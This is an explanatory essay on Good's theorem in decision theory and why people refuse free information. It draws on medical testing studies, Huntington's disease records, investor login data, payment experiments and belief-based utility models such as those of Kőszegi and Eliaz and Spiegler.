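# Why people refuse free information, and what this means for Good's theorem

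## Good's theorem and what would count as an exception

Good's theorem, a result in decision theory, concerns a person who must choose among several acts, is unsure of some fact that affects their outcomes, and may look at a piece of evidence before choosing. If looking is free, the expected utility of looking first is never lower than that of choosing at once, and it is higher if the evidence might change the choice for the better. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theorem is named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a note on it in 1967.

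People often refuse free information. Some decline medical tests, some avoid checking their investment accounts, and some pay not to learn a result. Whether these refusals are mistakes or fall outside the theorem depends on what the theorem requires.

### The theorem and its proof

The person in the theorem assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and a utility to each act in each state, and picks the act with the highest expected utility. When she learns something, she updates by conditionalization, which means her new probability for a state is her old probability for that state given what she has learned.

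Write u(A, K) for the value of act A in state K, and P for her probabilities before looking. Let A* be the act she would choose without looking. Now suppose she looks and sees result e. Some act, call it Aₑ, is best in the light of e. Since A* is still available, Aₑ must do at least as well as A* given e:

Σ P(K | e) · u(Aₑ, K) ≥ Σ P(K | e) · u(A*, K), summing over the states K.

The same holds for every result she might see. If we multiply each inequality by the probability of its result and add them up, the left side becomes the expected utility of looking and then choosing. The right side becomes the expected utility of choosing A* without looking, because the same act A* appears under every result. Looking therefore has at least as high an expected utility as not looking, which proves the theorem. It is strictly better unless some single act is best, or tied for best, whatever the result.

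In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income and can either impose one tax regime on all fifty American states or pick the best regime for each state separately. The second policy cannot bring in less, because the government can still pick the same regime everywhere. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage gives the matching reason for information: "the person is free to ignore the observation." Much of the later dispute is about whether real people are free to do this.

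Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. If a probability is only a relation between a hypothesis and some body of evidence, the probability that a horse will win given one fact about its jockey is as correct as the probability given everything known about the race. Ayer's puzzle was why we should bet on the second probability rather than the first. Good answered that betting on the fuller evidence has the higher expected utility. He was not the first to see this. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits the first published version to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, in 1931. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that her version covered a special series of bets. Frank Ramsey had a version in an unpublished note, and Savage proved another in 1954.

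### A worked example

Suppose a patient has a 0.3 chance of being ill and must decide whether to undergo a treatment that helps the ill and is a burden to the healthy. The values are these:

| | Ill (0.3) | Healthy (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 60 | 80 | 74 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 100 | 70 |

Without a test, the patient should take the treatment, which gives her an expected utility of 74. Now a doctor offers her a free test that is never wrong. If it shows that she is ill, she takes the treatment and gets 60. If it shows that she is healthy, she goes without and gets 100. Her expected utility before the test is then 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 100 = 88, so the test is worth 14. She would take the treatment anyway if she were ill, so all of this gain comes from the cases in which she is healthy and the test spares her a needless treatment that would have lowered her utility by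 20.

An imperfect test can still be worth having. Suppose the test detects 90 per cent of illnesses and correctly clears 80 per cent of healthy people. Treating only after a positive result then has an expected utility of 83.4, so this test is worth 9.4. It can still do harm, because there is a 3 per cent chance that the patient is ill and the test misses it, in which case she goes untreated and ends with 0 instead of 60. The theorem allows for such cases because it is about expected utility. Ahmed and Salow make the same point about a racing tip, which may mislead the person who listens to it.

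A weak test can carry information and still be worth nothing. If a test detects 60 per cent of illnesses and clears half of healthy people, a negative result lowers the probability of illness only from 0.30 to about 0.26. Treatment is the better choice whenever that probability is above 0.25, so she would take the treatment whatever the result.

A graph shows the general pattern. Let p be the probability of illness. Treating is worth 80 − 20p and not treating is worth 100 − 100p. The patient chooses whichever is worth more, so the value of her best choice is a convex (upward-bending) curve with a kink at p = 0.25. A test replaces her present p with one of several later values whose average is p. On a convex curve, the average height at those later values is at least the height at p, which is Good's theorem again. The perfect test sends p to 0 or 1, where the curve's height is 100 or 60. At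 p = 0.3, the straight line joining those two points is at 88 and the curve is at 74. Savage proved that no observation can add more than the gap between the curve and that line, so no test could be worth more than 14 to this patient. Ramsey had drawn the same kind of curve in his manuscript, which Skyrms reproduces in *The Value of Knowledge*.

### What the proof takes for granted

For Good's theorem to hold, the person has to maximise expected utility in Savage's sense, with states of the world that do not depend on the act she chooses. The theorem fails in some rival theories of rational choice. Skyrms shows this for Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which an act can count as good because it is evidence of something good, and Pettigrew discusses others that give extra weight to risk.

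She must also be certain that she will conditionalize on the information and then choose the best act in its light. Skyrms gives an example of failing each requirement. A prisoner who believes that his captor is about to insert a worm into his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows has no reason to want the experiment. A compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusions from the evidence but then picks the worst act available, has no reason to want it either. In ordinary life, someone who expects to panic at bad news or misread a test report also fails to meet the condition. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that reasonable doubt about whether one will handle information properly can even oblige a person to prefer ignorance.

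The theorem assumes that nobody else reacts to what the decision-maker knows. Economists have long accepted an exception when others do react, because ignorance can help someone bargain or commit to a course of action. In the medical example, suppose an insurer sees every test result and charges patients who test positive a premium that costs them 50. The patient now has a 0.3 chance of losing 50, an expected loss of 15. The test is worth only 14 to her, so she does better to decline it. This does not contradict the theorem, because the test was not free. She can disregard a positive result when she decides about treatment, but her premium still rises.

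The theorem also assumes that every option stays open after she learns the result and that the value of an outcome does not depend on what she knows. To show how looking can destroy an option, Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment but uses it up beforehand by lighting it to make sure it is dry.

The philosophers and statisticians Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld (2008), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, build both conditions into a definition. They call information cost-free if it leaves every option open and if a person who ignores it in choosing is exactly as well off as she would have been without it. This is stricter than the everyday sense of "free". In their example, a taxi driver threatens to tell a passenger the ending of the mystery play she is on her way to see. The driver asks no fee for the information, and she can still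 see the play after hearing it, but she can no longer watch it without knowing the ending. Whether we describe this as losing an option or as the same option becoming worth less to her, ignoring what she heard does not restore the evening she would have had. The information is therefore not cost-free, and paying the driver to keep quiet is consistent with Good's theorem.

Medical news can have the same structure. Savage imagines a sick person who is already sure of getting the best care and can find out whether the illness is mortal. He may be able to live fairly cheerfully with the fear that he might die soon, but know that certainty would make the rest of his life agony. Since his care can't be improved, the answer has little instrumental value, meaning that it would do little to help him make a better decision, and it would hurt him whatever he did with it.

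### Which refusals bear on the theorem

Most ignorance is not an exception to Good's theorem, because the theorem is about free information and people leave almost everything unread because reading takes time. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of the economic and psychological research, sets two criteria for active avoidance. The person must be aware that the information is available, and must either have free access to it or be someone who would avoid it even if access were free. Somebody who skips an expensive medical test may be saving money, avoiding the result, or both, and may cite the price to hide the fear. If the test is free and has no effect on insurance, refusing it clearly meets the criteria.

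Knowing that information exists usually does not mean knowing what it contains. For example, a lecturer can know that the student ratings are in without knowing whether they are good. However, Golman and colleagues also count people as avoiding information if they know the content but prefer not to face it. An example is an author who knows that a journal has rejected her paper and does not read the reviewers' comments.

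Psychologists often use a related term, deliberate ignorance, which Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel (2016) define in *Homo Ignorans* as the conscious choice not to seek or use knowledge. This definition doesn't require the information to be free, so it includes some people who would look if looking were easier or cheaper. It also includes people who already have knowledge and decide not to use it.

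Neither definition is quite the same as a conflict with Good's theorem. If no possible result could change what a person does, looking and not looking have the same expected utility, so she may decline without inconsistency. Refusing without paying conflicts with the theorem only when the result might have led to a better choice. But free information never has negative value under the theorem's conditions, so a person who gives up money to avoid it is either not maximizing expected utility or facing information that was not strictly free. This is true even when the information seems useless, which makes payment stronger evidence than refusal alone.

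So either a person who refuses free information is making a mistake, or one of the theorem's conditions fails in her case, most plausibly the condition that her well-being does not depend on what she knows. Savage considered both explanations when he wrote about the jealous spouse and the hypochondriac who would rather not find out. He thought it tempting to call them irrational, but perhaps better to admit that information that seems free may not be, because it can do psychological harm, though he added that this interpretation "may seem forced".

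His worry was that a theory of choice can be defended too easily against apparent exceptions. A pilot who risks his life in a stunt, apparently for nothing, looks irrational until we learn that he needs to convince his colleagues of his courage. It is less convincing to say that he needed to prove his courage to himself, and if we keep inventing needs to fit whatever people do, the theory becomes a tautology. Similarly, hidden costs of information explain a refusal only if there is evidence of them besides the refusal itself, for instance that people refuse more often when the possible news is worse but equally useful.

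Calling a refusal an error also needs independent support, and Savage's discussion of a different problem suggests what that support might be. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85, because the extra amount seems trifling next to the price of the car. Then he realizes that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car, and concludes that he was about to make a mistake. An error in this sense is a preference that the person gives up after thinking it through. Someone who refuses a free test, and refuses again after understanding what it could do for her, has not made that kind of error, though she may be wrong about something else, such as how bad the news would feel.

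## What surveys, records and experiments show about refusing information

Most evidence on how often people refuse information concerns their health. Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, pooled 92 studies and six American survey datasets, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. They estimated that 30.3 per cent of people avoid medical information or are likely to. Their estimates for individual diseases are below, with 95 per cent confidence intervals (roughly, the range of true rates that would fit the data).

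| Disease | Estimated avoidance | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.3% | 12.8% to 35.7% |
| Cancer | 29.1% | 23.3% to 34.8% |
| HIV | 31.7% | 24.6% to 38.9% |
| Huntington's disease | 40.4% | 26.0% to 54.8% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41.3% | 1.8% to 80.7% |

The rates are lowest for a manageable disease and highest for two incurable ones, which suggests that people avoid news more when they can do less about it. But the intervals overlap too much for us to be sure. The Alzheimer's figure comes from only three studies with a total of 251 participants, and its interval covers almost every possible rate. The pattern, if real, would be consistent with Good's theorem, because under the theorem people lose nothing by declining a result that can't improve any decision.

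### What the pooled rates measure

The 30 per cent figure from Offer and colleagues combines five kinds of measure, so it is not a rate of refusing free information. The measures were general avoidance, the stated likelihood of avoiding information, staying away from doctors, refusing a test, and failing to return for a result. Someone who tells an interviewer that she would rather not know has not refused anything, and someone who skips a check-up may be short of time or money. Most of the studies (87 per cent) were observational, so they recorded what people did or said without controlling how much time or money it would take to get the information. The number of participants is also less impressive than it looks, because one American study of HIV supplied 366,280 of them.

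According to *One in three people avoid information about their own health*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on these findings, insurers in countries such as Germany often pay for check-ups, which is one reason to doubt that price explains much of this. But a free check-up still takes an afternoon and may lead to further appointments.

Uncollected test results are better evidence, since the person has already taken the test and only has to hear the answer. Golman and colleagues describe a survey by Sullivan, Lansky and Drake (2004) of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18 per cent never returned for the result, and 23 per cent of these said they were afraid to get it. So only about 4 per cent of those tested said they had stayed away out of fear. Others may have been afraid without saying so, but many probably forgot,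 moved or found the trip inconvenient.

Offer and colleagues also found that avoidance was more common among people who expected stigma (a correlation of 0.36, from three studies) and those who felt overloaded with information (0.26). It was less common among those who felt able to manage their health (−0.28) and those who trusted the medical system (−0.25). These correlations are modest and do not establish causes, but several suggest reasons for refusing that are consistent with the theorem. A person who distrusts doctors may expect never to act on the result. A person who feels overloaded has to spend effort to understand anything more. Stigma depends on other people finding out, and the theorem assumes that nobody else reacts to what the decision-maker learns.

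These data give weaker evidence that people avoid information because they fear the news itself. Anxiety correlated only weakly with avoidance (0.14), and perceived threat had no correlation with it on average. The correlations for threat ranged from −0.42 to 0.28 across studies, so feeling threatened may lead people to seek information in some settings and avoid it in others.

### Testing for Huntington's disease

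Huntington's disease is a fatal brain disorder that usually begins in early middle age and has no cure. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the gene for it, and everyone who inherits the gene eventually becomes ill. A blood test for the gene has been available since 1993. The test is never wrong and is fairly cheap, yet *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) found that people rarely take it before they have symptoms.

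Hertwig and Engel put uptake of the test for Huntington's disease at 3 to 25 per cent of people at high risk, so at least three quarters go without it. The pooled studies found a much lower avoidance rate, 40 per cent, partly because some of them asked about intentions. One of the six on Huntington's disease, by Meissen and Berchek, asked 56 people at risk whether they meant to take a test. Oster and colleagues note that people are much readier to say they would take a genetic test than to take one. The 40 per cent therefore probably understates how many people go without the test, though some of those people are putting off the decision and have not refused for good.

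Oster and colleagues used records of 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada, whom researchers followed for about ten years. All of them knew their risk, and none had taken the test when they joined. About every nine months they answered questions about their lives and estimated their own chance of carrying the gene. A clinician also examined them for early signs of the disease but did not tell them the findings. About 7 per cent took the test during the study, and only about 5 per cent did so before any signs appeared. These rates are similar to those among people at risk in general, even though the study enrolled only people who had not taken the test.

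The test was cheap but not free. The laboratory charged $200 to $300, and fees for the neurologist and genetic counsellor whom most centres require people to see could double that. Insurance would cover this, but many people paid the bill themselves, probably to keep the result private. A few hundred dollars is little to pay for help with decisions about children and retirement. The loss of privacy may be a more serious drawback, as it was for the patient in the earlier example, who did better to decline a test that her insurer would see.

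The people in this study had made a deliberate choice. According to Georgetown University Medical Center, 733 of them gave two main reasons: there was no effective treatment, and they could not undo the knowledge once they had it. The lack of a treatment lowers the test's instrumental value. The second reason suggests that the test is not cost-free information in the strict sense, because a person who learns that she carries the gene can't restore her earlier peace of mind by ignoring the result.

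Even without a treatment, the result can be useful. Oster and colleagues compared people who were certain they carried the gene with people who were certain they did not, and found clear differences in five of eight life events. Those who knew they were carriers were more than twice as likely to retire. They were also more likely to divorce, to make major financial changes, to change their recreation and, in a very small sample, to have a pregnancy. If people plan differently once they know, the test could have changed the plans of those who declined it.

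People who did not know their status behaved almost exactly like people who were certain they did not carry the gene. CNN (2016) reported from Oster's research that those who did not know pursued more education and job training than people who knew they had the disease. This doesn't prove they were making a mistake, because someone with a 50 per cent chance of carrying the gene might still do best to plan for a healthy life, just as the same act was best in the treatment example at every probability of illness above 0.25. This defence is weaker for people whose symptoms put their chance above 90 per cent. Oster and colleagues found that even they mostly behaved like non-carriers, although there was some sign that they retired earlier.

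They also underestimated their risk. People who had not taken the test but whom a clinician judged almost certain to have the disease put their own chance of having it at 52 per cent on average, and 11 per cent of them said they had no chance. The disease can impair thinking, but people with much milder signs also gave estimates that were too low. So at least some of these people were missing or discounting evidence from their own bodies as well as declining a test.

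Testing became more common as signs appeared, although there was still no cure. In a separate group, 75 per cent of untested patients who had noticed symptoms went on to take the test for confirmation. Many people therefore avoid the test while the result is uncertain but are willing to take it once they have largely accepted the answer.

### Investors who stop looking

Checking an investment account takes a few seconds, and the provider records every login. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, predicted that investors would look more often when they expected good news, because paying attention makes a gain more pleasant and a loss more painful. Records from the American investment company Vanguard and Sweden's public pension authority matched this prediction, with people logging in more often when markets were rising.

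In *Financial Attention* (2015), Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues found that investors' daily logins to their accounts in 2007 and 2008 fell by 9.5 per cent after market declines. Some practical reasons would lead investors to log in more after a fall, such as wanting to buy shares cheaply or to sell losing shares to reduce their taxes. Investors also logged in much more often than they traded, so most logins did not lead to a decision to buy or sell.

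Investors who held only bonds logged in more when the stock market was down. Sicherman and colleagues take this as strong evidence that people look when they expect pleasant news, since a fall in share prices is not a loss for someone who owns no shares. The finding also helps to rule out the explanation that a falling market leaves people too busy or gloomy to check their accounts, because that should have affected these investors too. A few of them, however, may have logged in because they were thinking of buying shares at the lower price.

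Researchers can use weekend logins to separate the pleasure of looking at an account from the use of the information. The market is closed at weekends, so an investor who has checked her balance on Saturday learns nothing new by checking it again that weekend. Golman and colleagues report that investors were nevertheless more likely to log in several times over a weekend when the market had been up. Quispe–Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Utility* that brokerage investors pay disproportionate attention to good news they already know about their shares.

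These records are good evidence that the content of news affects how much people want to look at it, but they are weaker evidence of refusal. An investor who doesn't log in may just be busy that day and look the following week. If she has heard that the market fell, she already knows roughly what her account would show. She may also be saving for a distant retirement with no intention of trading, in which case looking wouldn't help her make any decision, and not looking is consistent with the theorem. Not looking would conflict with the theorem more clearly if she might have traded after seeing her account, but login counts don't identify such investors. Not every study finds the effect, either. Sicherman and colleagues cite a smaller study by Gherzi and others (2014) with mixed results.

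### Paying not to know

A person who skips an appointment or doesn't log in may only want to save time and effort. Experimenters can rule this out by charging people to avoid the information.

Ganguly and Tasoff (2016), in *Fantasy and Dread*, ran an experiment of this kind with 194 participants, mostly college students, who could be tested for two types of herpes. Type 1 usually causes cold sores and type 2 usually causes genital herpes. Neither is curable, but drugs can shorten outbreaks and make a person less likely to infect a partner, so a test result could be useful. Participants first read about both types and saw photographs. Ganguly told Connecticut Public (2014) that the type 2 pictures were meant to make them "really not want to have the disease."

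For each type, a student chose either to take the test and receive $11 or to decline it and receive $1. Choosing the $1 meant giving up $10 to avoid the result. Other questions reversed the payments, so that a student could give up $10 to get the test. About one student in ten would then give blood, and the experimenters would carry out one of that student's choices, picked at random. If the student had declined the test, a technician would still draw the blood and then discard it, so nobody could avoid the needle by refusing. An independent laboratory would send the results to the student, and neither the researchers nor the student's doctor would see them.

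The main analysis covered the 96 students who did this task before a separate experiment with lotteries. About 5 per cent of them paid to avoid the type 1 result and 16 per cent paid to avoid the type 2 result, or roughly five and fifteen people. In the full group of 194, the shares were closer, at 6.7 and 11.9 per cent. In both groups, more students paid to avoid the worse news, type 2, although on average they thought they had only a 10 per cent chance of carrying it, compared with 34 per cent for type 1.

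This is close to the independent evidence needed to address Savage's worry about invented costs. The two tests required the same blood sample and offered the same privacy, and a type 2 result was not obviously less useful. The main difference was how bad the news could be. But Ganguly and Tasoff did not find the same pattern when they asked 236 other people about two imaginary diseases. These participants feared one disease much more than the other (an average of 6.1 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale), yet similar shares avoided testing (15 and 16 per cent). Those choices were hypothetical, and a more serious disease may also give people more reason to plan ahead.

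Even in the herpes experiment, some refusals are hard to interpret. Ganguly and Tasoff later asked the students whether they would like to know if they had either type of herpes. Of the 25 who had paid to avoid a test, 15 said yes. Some may have misread the earlier choices, and others may have given the answer that sounded more responsible. Of the ten who said no, nine expected a positive result to cause unnecessary stress or anxiety. Five worried that other people would find out and three worried about insurers, despite the promise of confidentiality. For those students, the experiment had not entirely removed the external reasons to avoid knowing.

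Paying to avoid a result was also less common than paying to get one. About 23 per cent of the full group gave up $10 to take the type 1 test, and 25 per cent did so for type 2. Most, 114 of the 194 students, did neither. The experiment therefore shows only that a minority will pay to remain ignorant.

The lottery experiment shows how much such choices can depend on the setting. Each participant had one envelope with a one in ten chance of containing $10 and another with a one in ten chance of containing $100. They would open both within the hour, and opening one sooner could not help them make any decision. Even so, 43 per cent paid 50 cents to open the $100 envelope early, and 25 per cent paid the same amount to wait. Those who paid to wait were only delaying the answer, and some may have enjoyed the suspense. Across all the choices, 83 per cent of participants paid either to hurry or to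 delay. When Ganguly and Tasoff repeated the experiment with 99 people, using dice and banknotes that everyone could see, only 34 per cent paid. They suspect that participants were more frugal because the experimenter was close by.

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, tested whether early bad news makes people less willing to learn the rest. Participants either took an intelligence test or had other participants rate their attractiveness. After receiving private feedback that hinted at their final result, they could choose whether to learn it in full. Golman and colleagues report that people whose early feedback was worse than they had expected were less likely to want the full result, and that some paid to avoid it. Eil and Rao found no such effect in a task that had nothing to do with participants' own qualities, so disappointing results alone do not make people less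 curious. Learning one's exact score in a laboratory seldom improves a later decision, so participants who merely declined it were not violating Good's theorem. Those who paid to avoid it are harder to reconcile with the theorem, unless knowing the score would itself have made them worse off.

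## Formal models in which beliefs affect well-being

In economists' models of belief-based utility, a person's well-being depends directly on what she believes as well as on what happens to her, so knowing something can itself make her worse off. Much of this work builds on the theory of psychological expected utility, which Andrew Caplin and John Leahy published in 2001.

### How dread can outweigh a useful test

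Caplin and Leahy's model has two periods. In the first, a person's experience and her beliefs about the second period together put her in a psychological state, such as calm or dread. The second period brings an outcome and, with it, another psychological state. She attaches a utility to each state and chooses whatever gives her the highest expected utility over them. She still updates by conditionalization and cannot choose her beliefs, so the main change from Savage's theory is that psychological states carry utility. *Emotional Decision-Makers and Anomalous Attitudes towards Information* (Barigozzi and Levaggi 2008) uses a simple version in which total utility is the sum of her present feeling about the future and the expected value of the future itself.

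In the earlier example, a patient with a 0.3 chance of being ill expects 74 without the medical test and 88 with it, so the test is worth 14. Suppose she also has a feeling that depends on how likely she thinks illness is: 0 if she is certain she is healthy, −5 at her present 0.3, and −70 if she is certain she is ill. If she declines the test, she stays at −5. If she takes it, she has a 0.7 chance of feeling 0 and a 0.3 chance of feeling −70, which averages −21. The test would gain her 14 through better treatment but lose her 16 on average through worse feelings, so she refuses it.

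Good's theorem still holds, because this test is not free. If she took it and ignored the result when choosing her treatment, she would end up with 74 − 21 = 53, compared with 69 if she had never looked.

Small changes to her feelings reverse the decision:

| Feeling at 0, 0.3 and 1 | Total without the test | Total with the test | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −5, −70 | 74 − 5 = 69 | 88 − 21 = 67 | Refuse |
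| 0, −5, −60 | 74 − 5 = 69 | 88 − 18 = 70 | Accept |
| 0, −21, −70 | 74 − 21 = 53 | 88 − 21 = 67 | Accept |

In the last row, certainty of illness feels as bad as in the first, yet she takes the test. So disliking bad news is not enough to make someone avoid it. Any test leaves her believed chance of illness unchanged on average, so if her feelings worsen in a straight line as that chance rises, the relief after good news exactly balances the distress after bad news.

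The test makes her feel worse on average only if her feelings are concave in her belief, meaning that each further rise in the chance of illness hurts more than the one before. For her to refuse the test, the curve must also bend enough that the emotional loss exceeds the value of better treatment. In the second row the curve is concave, but the emotional loss is only 13 and the better treatment is worth 14, so she takes the test.

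Uncertainty can also feel worse than learning the result does on average. If a 0.3 chance of illness felt like −40 to her, the test would improve her average feeling by 19, and she would want it even if it couldn't change her treatment.

Anticipatory feelings can also make preferences inconsistent over time, because people have them only before the outcome. Suppose that in a month a patient will have either an operation worth 55 on average or a safer drug worth 50, and that dreading the operation for the month would lower her well-being by 10. At the start of the month, she prefers the drug, because the operation is worth only 45 after subtracting the dread. By the last day, the dread is over, so she prefers the operation, by 55 to 50. If she knows she will switch, she will dread the operation all month anyway, so she has a reason to commit to the drug in advance.

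This general kind of inconsistency gives people another motive for ignorance. *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) mentions models in which someone who lacks self-control avoids information today to discipline her future self. In an older model by David Kreps and Evan Porteus (1978), people can care about the timing of news in itself, so someone may prefer to learn an outcome late even if she could learn it early for free.

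### Which news an anxious patient avoids

Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, used Caplin and Leahy's approach to work out when fear will keep patients away from a doctor. His patient has an unknown diagnosis s, which sets the best health she can reach, and chooses a treatment t. An unsuitable treatment costs her l(s, t), so her later health is s − l(s, t). Her utility now is u(expected health), where the expectation depends on what she knows. She can learn s for free. If she doesn't, she chooses t*, the treatment with the smallest expected loss. She prefers not to know when

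u(E[s]) − E[u(s)] > u(E[s]) − u(E[s − l(s, t*)]).

The left side is the emotional harm from learning the diagnosis, leaving aside any improvement in treatment. The right side is the benefit of choosing the right treatment, including the comfort of expecting better health. The right side is never negative, so a patient avoids the diagnosis only if the left side is positive, which requires u to be concave.

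However frightened a patient is, she will want to be tested if her expected health when treated without a diagnosis is no better than her health would be with the worst diagnosis, properly treated. The patient in the earlier example has an expected health of 74 without a test, and the worst diagnosis properly treated gives her 60, so enough fear could still make her refuse the test.

In the model, nobody avoids a diagnosis when every possible condition is perfectly treatable, because then no answer is bad news. Kőszegi's example is diarrhoea, which is easy to cure whether the cause is food poisoning or a virus. This kind of anxiety also can't explain why people neglect sunscreen or hand-washing, since they can take these precautions without learning anything.

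A more surprising prediction is that fear keeps people away from the doctor only in serious cases, even though in an ordinary cost-benefit calculation a more alarming symptom gives them more reason to go. When the possible diagnoses are close together, a patient's utility curve is almost straight over the range between them, so the risk of bad news does little emotional harm. Halving that range roughly halves the benefit of better treatment but cuts the emotional harm to about a quarter. A woman might see a doctor about an inflammation that is very unlikely to be cancer but stay away when she finds a lump.

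This result requires that small errors in treatment do harm at least in proportion to their size. Barigozzi and Levaggi assume instead that the harm grows with the square of the error, which makes small errors almost harmless. They find that a patient may then prefer complete ignorance to complete information even when little is uncertain.

Kőszegi also shows that, under certain conditions, an anxious patient will go either to the best doctor available or to none. One condition is that she is equally averse to information at every level of expected health. Without such conditions, she may prefer a worse test. The patient who refused the perfect test could accept the earlier imperfect one, which was worth 9.4. A positive result would raise her believed chance of illness to about 0.66, and a negative result would lower it to about 0.05. If these beliefs feel like −28 and 0, her average feeling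 after the test is about −11.5, which is 6.5 worse than before. The treatment benefit is larger, so she takes the test. Barigozzi and Levaggi derive such cases and conclude that partial information can help anxious people. They quote a related proposal by Caplin and Eliaz (2003) to make a bad AIDS test result less informative, so that fear would deter fewer people from testing.

### Evidence on treatment and seriousness

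In their review, Golman and colleagues describe a study by Yaniv, Benador and Sagi (2004) that varied whether a condition was treatable, how common it was and how accurate the test was. Between 33 and 47 per cent of people were willing to take the test when there was no treatment, and between 80 and 93 per cent when there was one. This large effect is in the direction Kőszegi's model predicts, but Good's theorem also leads us to expect much the same, since a treatment gives people a use for the result.

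Neither the prevalence of the condition nor the accuracy of the test made a difference. Golman and colleagues suggest that hope and worry may have cancelled each other out, or that people differed too much for an effect to show. Either way, these results do not support the dread model, in which both factors can change how much distress a test causes.

A study by Ferrer and others (2015), described in the same review, distinguishes better between the explanations. People who expected bad news to devastate them were less keen to have it, unless they believed they could reduce the risk. Expected devastation has no role in the standard theory, but it matters in Kőszegi's model, where being able to act can outweigh it.

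In *Strategic Ignorance and the Perceived Efficacy of Taking Action*, Balietti, Budjan and colleagues (2026) offered participants in India information on how much air pollution shortened average life expectancy in their district, and later asked them to recall it. Participants recalled it better when the researchers had increased their sense that their actions could make a difference. The improvement was greatest among those who had started out optimistic, and an experiment in the United States confirmed the pattern. This supports a link between feeling able to act and facing bad news. But better recall could mean either that more people chose to look or that those who looked remembered more, so it is not direct evidence about refusals.

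Some evidence also supports the prediction about serious cases. Kőszegi cites Caplan (1995), who found that women whose breast cancer symptoms were getting worse waited longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms were steady or disappearing. Meechan and others (2002) found longer delays among women who had a relative with breast cancer. Fear is a plausible reason for both findings, but Kőszegi uses them to motivate his model and does not claim that they confirm its specific predictions.

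### People who pay for useless news

If feelings about the future were always concave, people would avoid all news they could not use. Golman and colleagues consider this a major weakness of the explanation, because people often seek out such news.

In an experiment reported in *Paying for confidence*, Eliaz and Schotter (2010) hid $20 in one of two boxes and asked each participant to choose one. Box A was the better choice in both possible situations, because it was certain to hold the money in one and had a 60 per cent chance of holding it in the other. Knowing which situation applied could not improve anyone's choice, yet 18 of 23 participants paid 50 cents to find out before choosing.

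Some participants may not have noticed that the information was useless. Eliaz and Schotter therefore asked another group to state in advance which box they would choose in each situation, and 11 of these 21 participants still paid. In a third group, participants could buy the information only after choosing a box, and just one of 21 did. The groups were small, but the difference between paying before and after the choice is too large to dismiss.

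Eliaz and Schotter conclude that people want to feel confident when they make a decision, and they model the value of confidence as a convex function of the chance of winning. Suppose this value is the square of the chance, and a participant can learn which of two equally likely situations she is in. Without the information, her chance of winning is 0.8, so the value is 0.64. With it, her chance is either 1 or 0.6, so the average value is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. Her overall chance of winning is 0.8 either way, but on average she feels better about her choice with the information.

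A belief-based model can therefore explain both paying for useless news and refusing useful news, depending on whether the curve relating beliefs to well-being is convex or concave. This flexibility revives Savage's worry about invented drawbacks. To test such a model, we need to know the curve's shape before we observe the choice.

### The objection from changing attitudes

Eliaz and Spiegler proved that adding any linear function of the probabilities to a person's utility leaves all her choices of information unchanged. For example, adding 100 times the patient's believed chance of illness to her feelings of 0, −5 and −70 changes them to 0, 25 and 30, so she now enjoys thinking that she is ill. The test would lower her average feeling from 25 to 9, the same loss of 16 as before, so she still refuses it. An observer who saw only which tests she took therefore could not tell whether she dreaded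 the illness or hoped for it.

They then considered a patient who wants the most accurate test when she is almost sure she is healthy but avoids accurate tests when she is almost sure she is ill. The model cannot produce this behavior, even though it seems natural for a frightened person.

To see why, we can draw her total utility, from treatment and feelings together, as a curve over her believed chance of illness, and join its two ends with a straight line. A conclusive test takes her to one end or the other, so its expected utility is the height of the line at her present belief. Suppose that when she is almost sure she is healthy, she likes this test at least as much as every weaker one, including one that would either confirm she is healthy or raise her believed chance of illness to 0.6. Then the curve at 0.6 can't be above the line. The same argument works for any other probability,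 so the curve is never above the line, and she must be willing to take the conclusive test however likely she thinks illness is.

The proof concerns someone who, when nearly certain, ranks a conclusive test above or below every alternative, so it does not rule out less extreme changes of attitude. If our patient's chance of illness were 0.25 and her feelings about it were worth −3.5, the perfect test would be worth 15 and would worsen her feelings by 14, so she would take it, although she refuses it at 0.3. Kőszegi's results also still hold, because he studies a patient with a given starting belief and does not compare her choices across beliefs.

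Investors look at their accounts more when they expect good news, as the objection supposes, but people at risk of Huntington's disease became more willing to take the test as symptoms appeared. Eliaz and Spiegler still think that fear drives some avoidance. They consider giving up expected utility, or letting a person's feelings depend on her earlier beliefs as well as her new ones, but they favour dropping the assumption that she updates by conditionalization.

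### Attention and chosen optimism

Russell Golman and George Loewenstein developed a model in which people still update by conditionalization, but the effect of a belief on a person depends on how much attention she pays to it. News attracts more attention the more it surprises her, and it surprises her more the further it moves her probabilities. Suppose an employee expects a poor evaluation, and this belief is worth −10 to her at her usual level of attention. Reading the evaluation will not change her belief on average, but if it doubles her attention, the average effect on her becomes −20. For a colleague who expects praise, the same doubling turns +10 into +20. The first employee avoids her evaluation and the second is eager to read hers, even though neither has concave feelings.

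In *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021) present their model as an answer to Eliaz and Spiegler. In the model, people want information for three reasons. It can have instrumental value, it can direct their attention towards pleasant beliefs and away from unpleasant ones, and it can satisfy curiosity, the urge to settle a question already on their minds. They tested the model in five online experiments with 2,361 participants.

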